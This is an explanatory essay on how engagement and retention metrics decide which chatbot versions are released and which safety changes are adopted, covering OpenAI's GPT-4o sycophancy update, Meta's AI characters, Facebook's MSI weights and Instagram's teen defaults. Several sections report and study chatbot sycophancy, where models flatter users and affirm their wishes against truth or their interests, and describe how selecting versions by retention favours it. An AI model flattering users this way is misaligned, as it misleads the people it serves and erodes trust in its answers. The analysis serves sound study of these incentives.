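# When the same product metrics drive growth and safety decisions at AI companies

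## How product metrics decide which version of a chatbot is released

A chatbot such as ChatGPT consists of a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies from large amounts of text, and the app or website through which people use it. The company behind it changes the model often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to a single ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, within a year of its launch. Before each update, staff choose among candidate versions partly by product metrics, which are numbers computed from how people use a product, such as visits, ratings or time spent. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in March 2026, according to an interview in BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), so a change that harmed one user in 10,000 would harm 90,000 people.

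The same metrics can determine how much weight a company gives to safety. Suppose it makes its chatbot suggest a break after a long conversation, or decline to agree that a user's neighbours are spying on him. Some people will then use the chatbot less. A manager who judges these safeguards by a usage metric will see them as faults and remove them.

Two companies, OpenAI and Meta, have described in some detail how they choose which version to release. OpenAI did so in the post named above. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Both accounts come from the companies themselves.

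### What the metrics measure

Daily active users (DAU) is the number of different people who use a product on a given day. Companies publish it as a sign of growth. For example, OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record highs for both daily and weekly users. DAU measures reach, so someone who checks one spelling counts as much as someone who talks to the chatbot until four in the morning. It does not show whether either person benefited.

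The raw count of users can't be used to compare versions in an experiment, because the company decides how many people see each one. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) made this point in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, based on their work at Microsoft. Meta uses a per-person measure called engagement breadth. Engagement means how often, how long and how actively people use a product. Breadth is the share of periods during the test in which a user was active, averaged over all users. Engagement depth is total use per person, averaged only over people who used the product at least once. A version that drives away occasional users can therefore raise depth even if nobody uses it more.

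Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, such as a day or a week. It is the usage metric most likely to reflect benefit, since people tend to abandon a tool that fails them. Kohavi and colleagues recommended a similar metric, sessions per user, as the main one to increase at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success but keeps daily, weekly and monthly return. Nick Turley, who leads the ChatGPT product, told BG2Pod that if he had to divide 100 points among metrics, he would put them all on long-term retention, because people who are still coming back after three months must be getting their problems solved. That inference is reasonable for a spreadsheet but weaker for a chatbot, because people may also return to a chatbot out of habit or loneliness, or because it flatters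 them. A week-long test also cannot measure return after three months, so it has to use short-term return as a proxy.

Turns per session, the number of messages exchanged in one sitting, and time spent are both ambiguous. A long conversation may be a good tutorial, or it may be a user trying repeatedly to get a straight answer. Kohavi and colleagues report that when a bug in a Bing experiment gave people very poor search results, queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked attractive next to such bad results. A fall can mean that users found the answer quickly or that they gave up. OpenAI says that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". Some teams add a second number to narrow the possibilities. *SkillChain* (2026), a paper on an AI shopping assistant, pairs the seconds spent on a reply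 with the share of sessions in which the user scrolls to the end to tell careful reading from skimming, though neither number shows whether the user bought the right thing.

Ratings measure users' opinions more directly. A thumbs up or thumbs down records what a user thought of one reply when they read it, though only some users vote. Nie and colleagues found several distortions in Meta's data. Users seldom gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and saved it for the concrete answer that followed. They also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, when the model was saying good night, so a system trained to predict thumbs would learn to score pleasantries highly.

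Win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer one version's answer to another's. It depends on the opponent, so 45% against a strong model may be a better result than 60% against a weak one. It also depends on what people look for when they choose. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with three chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked to pick one to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those people were more likely than the other participants to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

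### Sycophancy

These ratings tend to miss sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a form called social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than a claim. For example, a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the model replies that she did what was right for her, which contradicts her words but is what she hoped to hear.

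In two experiments with a total of 1,604 people, the same team had participants either read a reply about an invented dispute or discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the quarrel, by 28% in the invented case and 10% in the real one, a harm that neither ratings nor retention would record. The experiments measured whether participants intended to return, not whether they did.

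Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one model to behave in four ways, from "objective" to strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. About 400 participants then each used one of the four versions and rated it. The objective version received lower ratings for respectfulness and satisfaction than all the others, but the sycophantic versions scored no better than the model without special instructions.

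Sycophancy metrics can penalize a model for showing that it has listened. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested a standard set of sycophancy indicators on human answers that had been rewritten to show signs of listening first. The indicators flagged almost every rewritten answer as validating or more positive. A company that reduced such an indicator to zero might only make its model cold.

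### From candidate to launch

OpenAI staff try out many small changes to the training process separately, then combine the promising ones into a single updated model, which is a candidate for release. Training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. When choosing the signals, OpenAI considers, among other things, whether users like the answers. User signals, meaning ratings, choices between two answers and other user behaviour that a company feeds into training, can therefore shape a candidate before anyone tests it. Meta's team tried several, including a prediction of whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They judged such signals too easy to exploit for direct reinforcement learning and used two of them only to help pick good example answers for training.

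The next step is offline testing, which involves no live users. OpenAI tests candidates on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Meta's staff compare the new version with its predecessor and measure characteristics such as how often it refuses harmless requests or sounds preachy. Experts at OpenAI also spend time talking to the candidate, which the company calls "vibe checks". Candidates also go through safety evaluations, some of which can block a launch. OpenAI said in May 2025 that its blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, while tests for faults such as deception served more to track progress. It promised to change this arrangement after the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

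A surviving candidate goes to an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. Meta typically sends 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one for a week. It then calculates the "lift", the percentage by which the average for users of the new version exceeds the average for users of the current one. Seven of eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 had a positive lift, and the largest lifts were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Tests of this length are common. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), on Microsoft's coding assistant, reports tests that ran for five to fourteen days.

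A/B tests are useful because they assign users to versions at random. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) mention in *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of their textbook on such experiments, that subscribers to Microsoft's Office 365 who see more crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users both see more crashes and stay longer. Random assignment rules out that kind of explanation, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version. The experiment still establishes only that the version changed the metric, and staff have to judge for themselves that a higher metric is better.

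At the launch meeting, those in charge decide which version to release based on a scorecard, where some numbers have gone up and others down, and on what the expert testers noticed. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) of the music service Spotify write that the reasoning at this stage is seldom transparent and often differs from team to team. They propose writing down beforehand which results lead to which decision.

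### Guardrails and thresholds

Under the Spotify rule, a change must improve at least one success metric and must not worsen any guardrail metric by more than a set amount, whatever it gains elsewhere. In an advertising example from Bing, the aim was to raise revenue per user without degrading the main engagement metrics. A new layout with extra links raised revenue but hurt the user metrics, so it failed in that form.

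How the test treats missing evidence matters as much as the limit. For a guardrail, Schultzberg and colleagues require statistical evidence that any loss is smaller than the tolerated amount, so a version fails if there is too little data to show this. They also track "deterioration metrics", for which a version fails only if there is statistical evidence of a loss, so it passes if there is too little data. A company that puts a rare harm in the second category has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that uncertainty about that harm should not block release.

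A guardrail also does not necessarily protect people. Spotify's example is the number of podcast minutes played, which is meant to keep music from growing at the expense of podcasts. GitHub Copilot's guardrails include recurring engagement, which is sensible because a drop can warn that the model has become less useful. But a safety feature that made people use a chatbot less would also break this kind of guardrail.

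A safety threshold is a level of risk or harm, fixed beforehand, above which a release is stopped or more safeguards are required. The threshold stays the same from one release to the next, whereas a guardrail compares each new version with the current one, so small losses can add up. If a guardrail allows each release to harm one more user per 10,000 than the last, ten releases could all pass and together raise the number harmed by ten per 10,000.

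### Two rules, one set of results

Some companies prefer to combine everything into one score. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend a single "overall evaluation criterion", which may be a weighted combination of several goals. They argue that if a goal is as important as passenger safety on a cruise ship, a company can give it a very high weight or, "equivalently", make it a guardrail. An invented example shows that the two are not always equivalent.

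A company has to release one of three versions. Each raises daily return (the share of users who come back on a given day) by some number of percentage points and harms some number of users per 10,000. The weighted score is the gain minus *w* times the harm. Under the alternative rule, the company releases the version with the largest gain among those that harm no more than 9 users per 10,000.

| Version (invented) | Gain in daily return, points | Users harmed per 10,000 | Score with w = 0.1 | Score with w = 0.5 | Within the limit of 9? |
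|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 12 | **0.8** | −4.0 | No |
| B | 0.8 | 8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | **Yes, largest gain** |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.4 | **−2.4** | Yes |

Version A wins with *w* = 0.1, and version C wins with *w* = 0.5. A has the best score for every *w* below about 0.27 and C for every *w* above it, so no weight selects B, the version selected by the limit. Using a very high weight in effect means choosing the least harmful version available, while a limit only requires harm to stay below a set level.

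A tenth of a percentage point of 10,000 users is ten people, so setting *w* = 0.1 means accepting one harmed user in exchange for ten more who return that day. At *w* = 0.5, the exchange is one for fifty. Few executives would want to say this openly, which is one argument for requiring them to put the weight in writing. The limit is crude in a different way. It gives no credit for reducing the number of harmed users from 8 to 1, and it would bar a version that harmed 10 however much good it did. Under either rule, whoever sets the weight or the limit makes the safety decision, and the people at the launch meeting may only be applying it.

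### Choosing is already optimising

A product metric can distort a model even if the company never trains the model on it, because using the metric to choose which version to release is enough. Suppose a team produces eight versions that differ more or less by accident and releases the one with the best retention. Assume that retention and sycophancy follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve for each) across versions, and that the eight are independent draws. The best retention score of the eight is then on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between retention and sycophancy is 0.5, the released version's expected sycophancy is 0.5 × 1.42 = 0.71 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than in about three-quarters of versions, even though nobody trained for this or wanted it. Expected sycophancy is 0.28 standard deviations above the mean when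 the team chooses between two versions, and about 1.0 when it chooses among 27.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and the true figure may depend on how much the versions already flatter users. Naveed and Fain's results are consistent with a strong link among frank versions and almost none among versions that already flatter. Chance also weakens the effect, because a version that wins by luck isn't necessarily more sycophantic than the others.

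AI companies do choose among many versions of a model before release. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for one, publishes a ranking that is influential in the industry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same site, but they also ran their own test by entering one model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them even though the gap was within the margin of error. Two slightly different variants of a second model scored 1059 and 1097. A company can therefore gain just by choosing to publish the better score.

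The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Retention goes with benefit to users as long as versions differ mainly in usefulness, but staff who select hard for retention will also find versions that bring people back by other means. Meta encountered an example of Goodhart's law with its twelfth version. The team used a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. On prompts from real users, it favoured the new version over the old in 70.7% of comparisons, against 50 to 65% for successful versions. In the A/B test, however, breadth barely moved and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate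 above 65% as a warning. This helps protect engagement when the reward model is a poor guide to it, but doesn't address the question Bing's bug raised, which is whether engagement is itself a poor guide to benefit.

Metrics also affect the people who work towards them. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Effort on one task makes effort on another harder, so a strong reward for what is easily measured draws effort away from what is not. If there are two tasks and the employer cannot measure the second at all, the best bonus rate on the first is B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂), all divided by a positive term that allows for risk. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, C₁₂ is how much work on one task makes further work on the other harder,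 and C₂₂ is how much work on the second task makes further work on that same task harder. The more valuable the unmeasured task and the more the two compete, the smaller the bonus should be. It can fall to zero, which is how the model explains fixed wages in jobs where good measures of output exist.

A product team with a retention target and a general duty to look after users is in much the same position, though Holmström and Milgrom's model describes the staff, not the software they build. Besides weaker bonuses, their analysis supports giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee and those that are hard to measure to another. In an AI company, the pay and promotion of the people who judge whether a version is safe would then not depend on that version's growth.

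## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" measure

Facebook (now Meta) had separate integrity teams to reduce harmful content, but it judged their proposals partly by a growth metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI). MSI is a weighted count of comments, reshares, reactions and likes. In 2018, Facebook made it the target of its News Feed, the algorithmically ranked list of posts that users see when they open the site.

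Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the civic integrity team, disclosed in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky et al.), Gizmodo's index to them, puts their number at more than 1,300. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) broke the MSI story in The Wall Street Journal. Many of the documents are posts and memos by individual employees, so they are good evidence of what those employees found or feared but weaker evidence of why executives acted as they did. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker warned that outsiders easily misread the documents.

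### How the measure worked

Facebook said it adopted MSI for users' wellbeing. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research finding that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people than interacting with each other. He said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. That month, Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had already cut time spent by roughly 5%.

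Facebook had a second reason, according to internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two reasons are compatible, and an employee gave both in a training video that Hagey and Horwitz describe. The employee said that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

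Facebook staff had little over a month to choose the weights. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, describes a December 2017 note in which they explained how they did it. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting.

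A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text, earned 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment needed only about five different words to qualify. (Metz reports 15 points for accepting an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30.) Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was a shared group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. The invented example below uses a multiplier of 1 for friends.

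| Interaction | Points each | Baby photo, seen by friends | Attack on a political party, seen by strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 60 likes = 60 | 20 likes = 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 "love" = 50 | 30 "angry" = 150 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | none | 10 reshares = 50 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 comments = 120 | 20 comments = 600 |
| Sum | | 230 | 820 |
| Multiplier | | 1 | 0.3 |
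| **Score** | | **230** | **246** |

The two posts drew similar numbers of interactions, 74 and 80. If each interaction had counted for one point, the photo would have won by 74 to 24. The attack wins because of its 30-point comments, and a five-word insult earns as many points as a kind reply.

The table counts past interactions, but a feed-ranking algorithm has to predict them for each user. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between metrics used in a ranking formula, metrics used to decide whether to launch a change, and metrics used as goals for a team or company. Facebook used MSI for all three purposes. If an integrity team proposed giving predicted comments less weight in the formula, the change would therefore tend to lower MSI, which the company also used to judge the proposal.

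MSI worked for a while as a growth measure. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook daily. But in April 2018 staff had found that it was reducing daily active users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook was using a mixture of MSI and more video in 11 countries.

### Evidence that it favoured anger

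Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook an early complaint about the measure in the autumn of 2018. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people are "guilty of saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its self-care articles and animal stories did poorly. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher who investigated that November found that links with more negative comments got more clicks, at BuzzFeed and other popular publishers.

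In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their tone.

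Facebook's measurements of its own content are firmer evidence. Its researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, Merrill and Oremus reported in the Washington Post (*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, 2021). MSI thus gave extra points for interactions that harmful posts attracted unusually often, which is a clear case of Goodhart's law.

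The documents do not establish how much angrier Facebook became as a result. Hagey and Horwitz base their claim that the change was making Facebook angrier on warnings from staff and complaints from publishers and parties. Merrill and Oremus's claim that Facebook "systematically amped up some of the worst of its platform" for three years is an inference from the weights and the 2019 finding. Both claims are plausible, but neither is based on a measurement of the effect.

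An A/B test could not easily have measured whether parties posted more attacks because the algorithm rewarded them, since users in both halves of the test would have seen the additional attacks. Facebook did test its stated aim of making people better off. In 2018 it surveyed 100,000 people, comparing users who had the MSI ranking with a group from which it had withheld the change for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that general wellbeing did not differ between the groups. This is weak evidence against MSI, because ranking changes rarely affect such broad measures enough to detect, but it does not support the claim that MSI made people better off.

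### What the integrity teams proposed

Several proposals concerned reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted the item. Later proposals from colleagues addressed downstream MSI, a part of the algorithm that raised a post in a user's feed if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore rank highly for a user because it was likely to start an argument among strangers.

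Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health content cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. The integrity staff wanted to go further. The internal note *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes a planned month-long test in most of the countries that Facebook considered most at risk of violence, excluding the United States. The test had three conditions, covering 3% in total, and a control covering another 1%. The conditions would slow fast-moving reshares, demote deep ones, or remove downstream MSI from all content. One argument for the last change was that the software for recognising civic content missed much of it in these countries. Staff would judge the results by the amount of inflammatory content and misinformation, but also by "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

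In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented the proposal to extend the downstream change to Zuckerberg. According to her memo about the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but did not think Facebook could "go broad", and "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." That sentence is the most direct evidence that MSI acted as a guardrail metric on safety changes, though it is Stepanov's record of what Zuckerberg said and does not define "material". Hagey and Horwitz infer from the documents that Zuckerberg was worried about losing engagement. This is a natural reading, because Facebook had relaxed its reliance on MSI in 11 countries after finding that it reduced the number of daily users in India.

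The angry reaction took even longer to fix. From 2017 Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes, which it cut to four in 2018. In 2019 staff proposed lower values for "angry" and other reactions that were common on toxic posts, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. A staffer later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won and that the company had chosen not to distinguish between emotions, so the recorded objection in this case was not a loss of MSI. Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 likes in 2020, then set "angry" to zero that September. In the example above, that last change alone would reduce the attack's score from 246 to 201 and put the baby photo first.

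Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off. That holds for the angry reaction, but angry reactions were a very small part of the total. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion for "like". Even at five points each, angry reactions made up under 2% of the points from those three buttons. Removing downstream MSI from all content could have reduced engagement far more.

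The weights also interfered with Facebook's existing safeguards. When its software classified a post as harmful, the company could halve the post's ranking score. Scores averaged a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that they had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high would still top any feed after the score was halved.

Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, based on other internal documents, that Facebook also dropped some News Feed changes for political reasons. Facebook denied withholding changes because of their effect on any one party.

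### Facebook's reply and later changes

Facebook disputed the conclusions drawn from the documents more than the documents themselves. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which in some countries had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, called it "just plain false" that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research. He wrote that some ideas have trade-offs that are worse than the problem. That is a fair general point, but Clegg did not discuss MSI or say what trade-off had counted against the reshare proposal.

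In August 2021, two weeks before the Journal's story, Facebook announced a similar change for political content. Facebook's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) said that some engagement signals were better than others at showing what people found valuable, and that the company was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares. Backstrom told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

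Lowering the weight of a bad signal does not by itself help the algorithm identify good posts. When Facebook demoted political content, views of publishers it considered high quality fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, and complaints about misinformation rose, according to later reporting by the Journal quoted in Social Media Today.

### Ranking by something other than engagement

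The simplest alternative is to show the newest posts first. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people with a roughly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. The share of untrustworthy content they saw rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal feed used quality filters as well as engagement predictions, and a chronological feed loses much of both.

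Another option is to ask people what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They collected the first ten tweets the platform's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

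The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings normally vary). Its selection was also more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm increased time spent, even though it chose political tweets that people said they liked less than the newest ones.

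Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because the re-ranking removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that adopted this ranking might make users more comfortable without making them fairer to each other. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the study did not test whether people would come back to such a feed.

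A more recent study of the same platform, now called X, also found a gap between engagement and what people say they value. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) analysed the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users and how strongly the algorithm promoted each post. They trace the gap to tensions within engagement, which suggests that predicting engagement more accurately would not close it.

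At a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham and colleagues gathered evidence on how such changes affect retention. Several platforms said that predicted answers to survey questions about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth the user's time, correlated with long-term retention. The team knew of no clear public evidence of this correlation, and one platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' real answers.

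The public evidence is better for quality signals, which rate a post the same way for every viewer, for example as clickbait. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a holdout group. Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing some quality signals from the feeds of a random group of users. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. In a launch test of the usual week or two, removing the signals would probably have looked like an improvement.

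## Private accounts and time limits for teenagers on Instagram and TikTok

In 2019 a researcher at Meta's Instagram recommended making every teenager's account private by default. Meta did not do this for all teenagers until the end of 2024. In the meantime, its growth team, which works to increase the number of users, repeatedly estimated how many teenage users Instagram would lose if it made the change. These forecasts covered up to five years, much longer than a launch test does, but the outcome they predicted was the loss of users.

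The fullest account is Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google in the federal cases grouped as MDL 3047. It quotes hundreds of internal documents and depositions, usually a phrase at a time. The quotations are evidence of what employees wrote or said under oath, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose them, and the story connecting them is an allegation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has since refused to decide one district's case in the companies' favour without a trial, leaving the facts for a jury to decide.

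### The proposal and the growth team's answer

Only approved followers can see the posts on a private Instagram account. In the autumn of 2019, the researcher interviewed users in Los Angeles, and almost all of them thought that younger and new users should start with this setting. It offered less protection than many assumed, because strangers could still message the account's owner and tag or mention them in posts. The researcher therefore recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default and limiting tags, mentions and group messages on those accounts to people the teenager was already connected to.

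Meta asked the growth team how making teenagers' accounts private by default would affect its metrics. One early reply was that it would "smash engagement". Engagement would probably fall because strangers cannot see a private account's posts, so a new user gains fewer followers and likes and has less reason to come back. By the spring of 2020 the team had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year as a result. Researchers had also outlined a milder option, inviting teenagers to choose a private account, and noted that it would put engagement at less risk. In April 2020 Meta told its well-being researchers that it would not create any new default settings.

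The plaintiffs allege that leaders then asked the researchers to justify a decision the leaders had already made. In the resulting note, the researchers argued that limits on contact from strangers would block an important way for new users to form good connections with people they didn't know. That would be a real loss, for example to a teenager who wants an audience for her music. But one of the researchers had privately called the decision close to the worst case, so the note is poor evidence of why Meta made it.

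In August 2020, Meta was considering the proposal again, and its policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team recommended waiting. It forecast 2.2% fewer daily teenage users in five years if the proposal launched. Meta did not launch it. Employees later wrote that the growth impact was "too high" and that the company had scrapped the feature over growth concerns. The document setting out the teams' recommendations is stronger evidence than these remarks, because staff prepared it for the decision. It shows that the growth forecast was the main recorded objection, but not what each executive thought of the forecast.

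### What the estimates measured

The figures of 1.5 million and 2.2% are compatible because they measure different losses. Each year, 1.5 million teenagers would no longer open Instagram even once a month, while the daily teenage audience would be 2.2% smaller after five years. A teenager who cut back from every day to twice a week would add to the daily loss but not the monthly one. Converting one figure into the other would require the number of teenagers on which each forecast was based.

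An employee called the loss of 2.2% over five years "HUGE", and by Meta's standards it was, although it averages under half a percent a year. In another internal message that Lieff Cabraser quotes, the writer celebrates a ranking team for adding 0.1% to daily active users every half-year. At that pace, a gain of 2.2% would take 11 years, although the team's figure was not specific to teenagers. Meta also had a financial reason to value its youngest users. In an internal document, it estimated the lifetime value of someone who joined Facebook at 13 at about $350, more than for any other teenage year, because people who joined that young stayed longest.

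According to a Meta slide, the private default would prevent an estimated 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. The plaintiffs multiply this by 365 and allege that a year's delay "facilitated" 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. However, their first description of the slide does not limit the interactions to those with adults. The multiplication also assumes that the full reduction would have begun on the first day.

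Taken at face value, the two forecasts imply that Meta kept one monthly teenage user for roughly every 1,300 unwanted interactions it allowed (5.4 million × 365 ÷ 1.5 million). An unwanted interaction can be anything from spam to an adult's sexual approach to a child, so this ratio alone does not show that the decision was wrong, but the decision required a comparison of this kind. The passages that the plaintiffs quote from the August 2020 document include a percentage for the growth team's objection but none for the other teams' argument that the change "will increase teen safety" and is in line with what teenagers, parents and regulators expect.

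### The launches of 2021 and 2024

Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), the company's reply to the lawsuits, lists two relevant changes from 2021. Meta stopped adults from starting private chats with teenagers they weren't connected to. It also announced that accounts for new users under 16 in the United States would be private by default, and encouraged under-16s who already had accounts to switch to private ones.

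Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that this was not a true default. New users saw a screen asking whether they wanted a public or private account, with "private" already selected. Citing her testimony, the plaintiffs say Meta knew this design would produce fewer private accounts and chose it because of concerns about growth.

The restriction on messages also had gaps. In February 2022 Meta staff found that half of the message requests to teenagers still came from adults. The software did not block adults whose age it could not predict or senders who had not stated an age. An age-based default also cannot protect a teenager whom the company takes for an adult. According to one internal document, an estimated 30 to 40% of teenagers had registered as over 18.

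An employee complained that the private default had a "terrible impact" on teenage engagement and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". This is the best evidence in the brief for the growth team's side, but its weight is hard to judge, because a version that covered only new users under 16, who could decline it with one tap, would have had less benefit to detect.

By the end of 2024 Meta had made private accounts the default for all teenagers, as part of a set of restrictions called Teen Accounts. Meta reports that teenagers with these accounts experienced less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram overnight. It also says the private default "could hurt engagement and growth". Meta now agrees with its researcher about the benefit and accepts that the growth team's concern about engagement was at least reasonable.

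The dispute is over motive and delay. In a statement to Scripps News that KOAA published, Meta said that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". In a longer reply, Meta argues that the full record will show that it has put teenagers' safety ahead of growth for over a decade. The charge of selective quotation is a fair warning about the employees' jokes and complaints that fill much of the brief. It is weaker against the August 2020 recommendations, and Meta does not explain in its reply why it took four more years to introduce a default that it now calls the right thing to do.

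### Time spent as a goal

Instagram would have lost users by making teenagers' accounts private by default. Time limits for teenagers would also reduce time spent on the app, which was at one point a goal in its own right. Lieff Cabraser quotes a deposition in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, referred to Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that "teen time spent" be the top goal for 2017.

Joshua Simons, a former research scientist at Facebook, testified that bonuses went to teams that significantly increased engagement, including time spent. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told a jury in Oakland in August 2026 that reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on the number of users and the time they spent (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). Both men testified for parties suing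 Meta, and Béjar had left the company by the end of 2021. Meta rejects the claims in the Oakland case.

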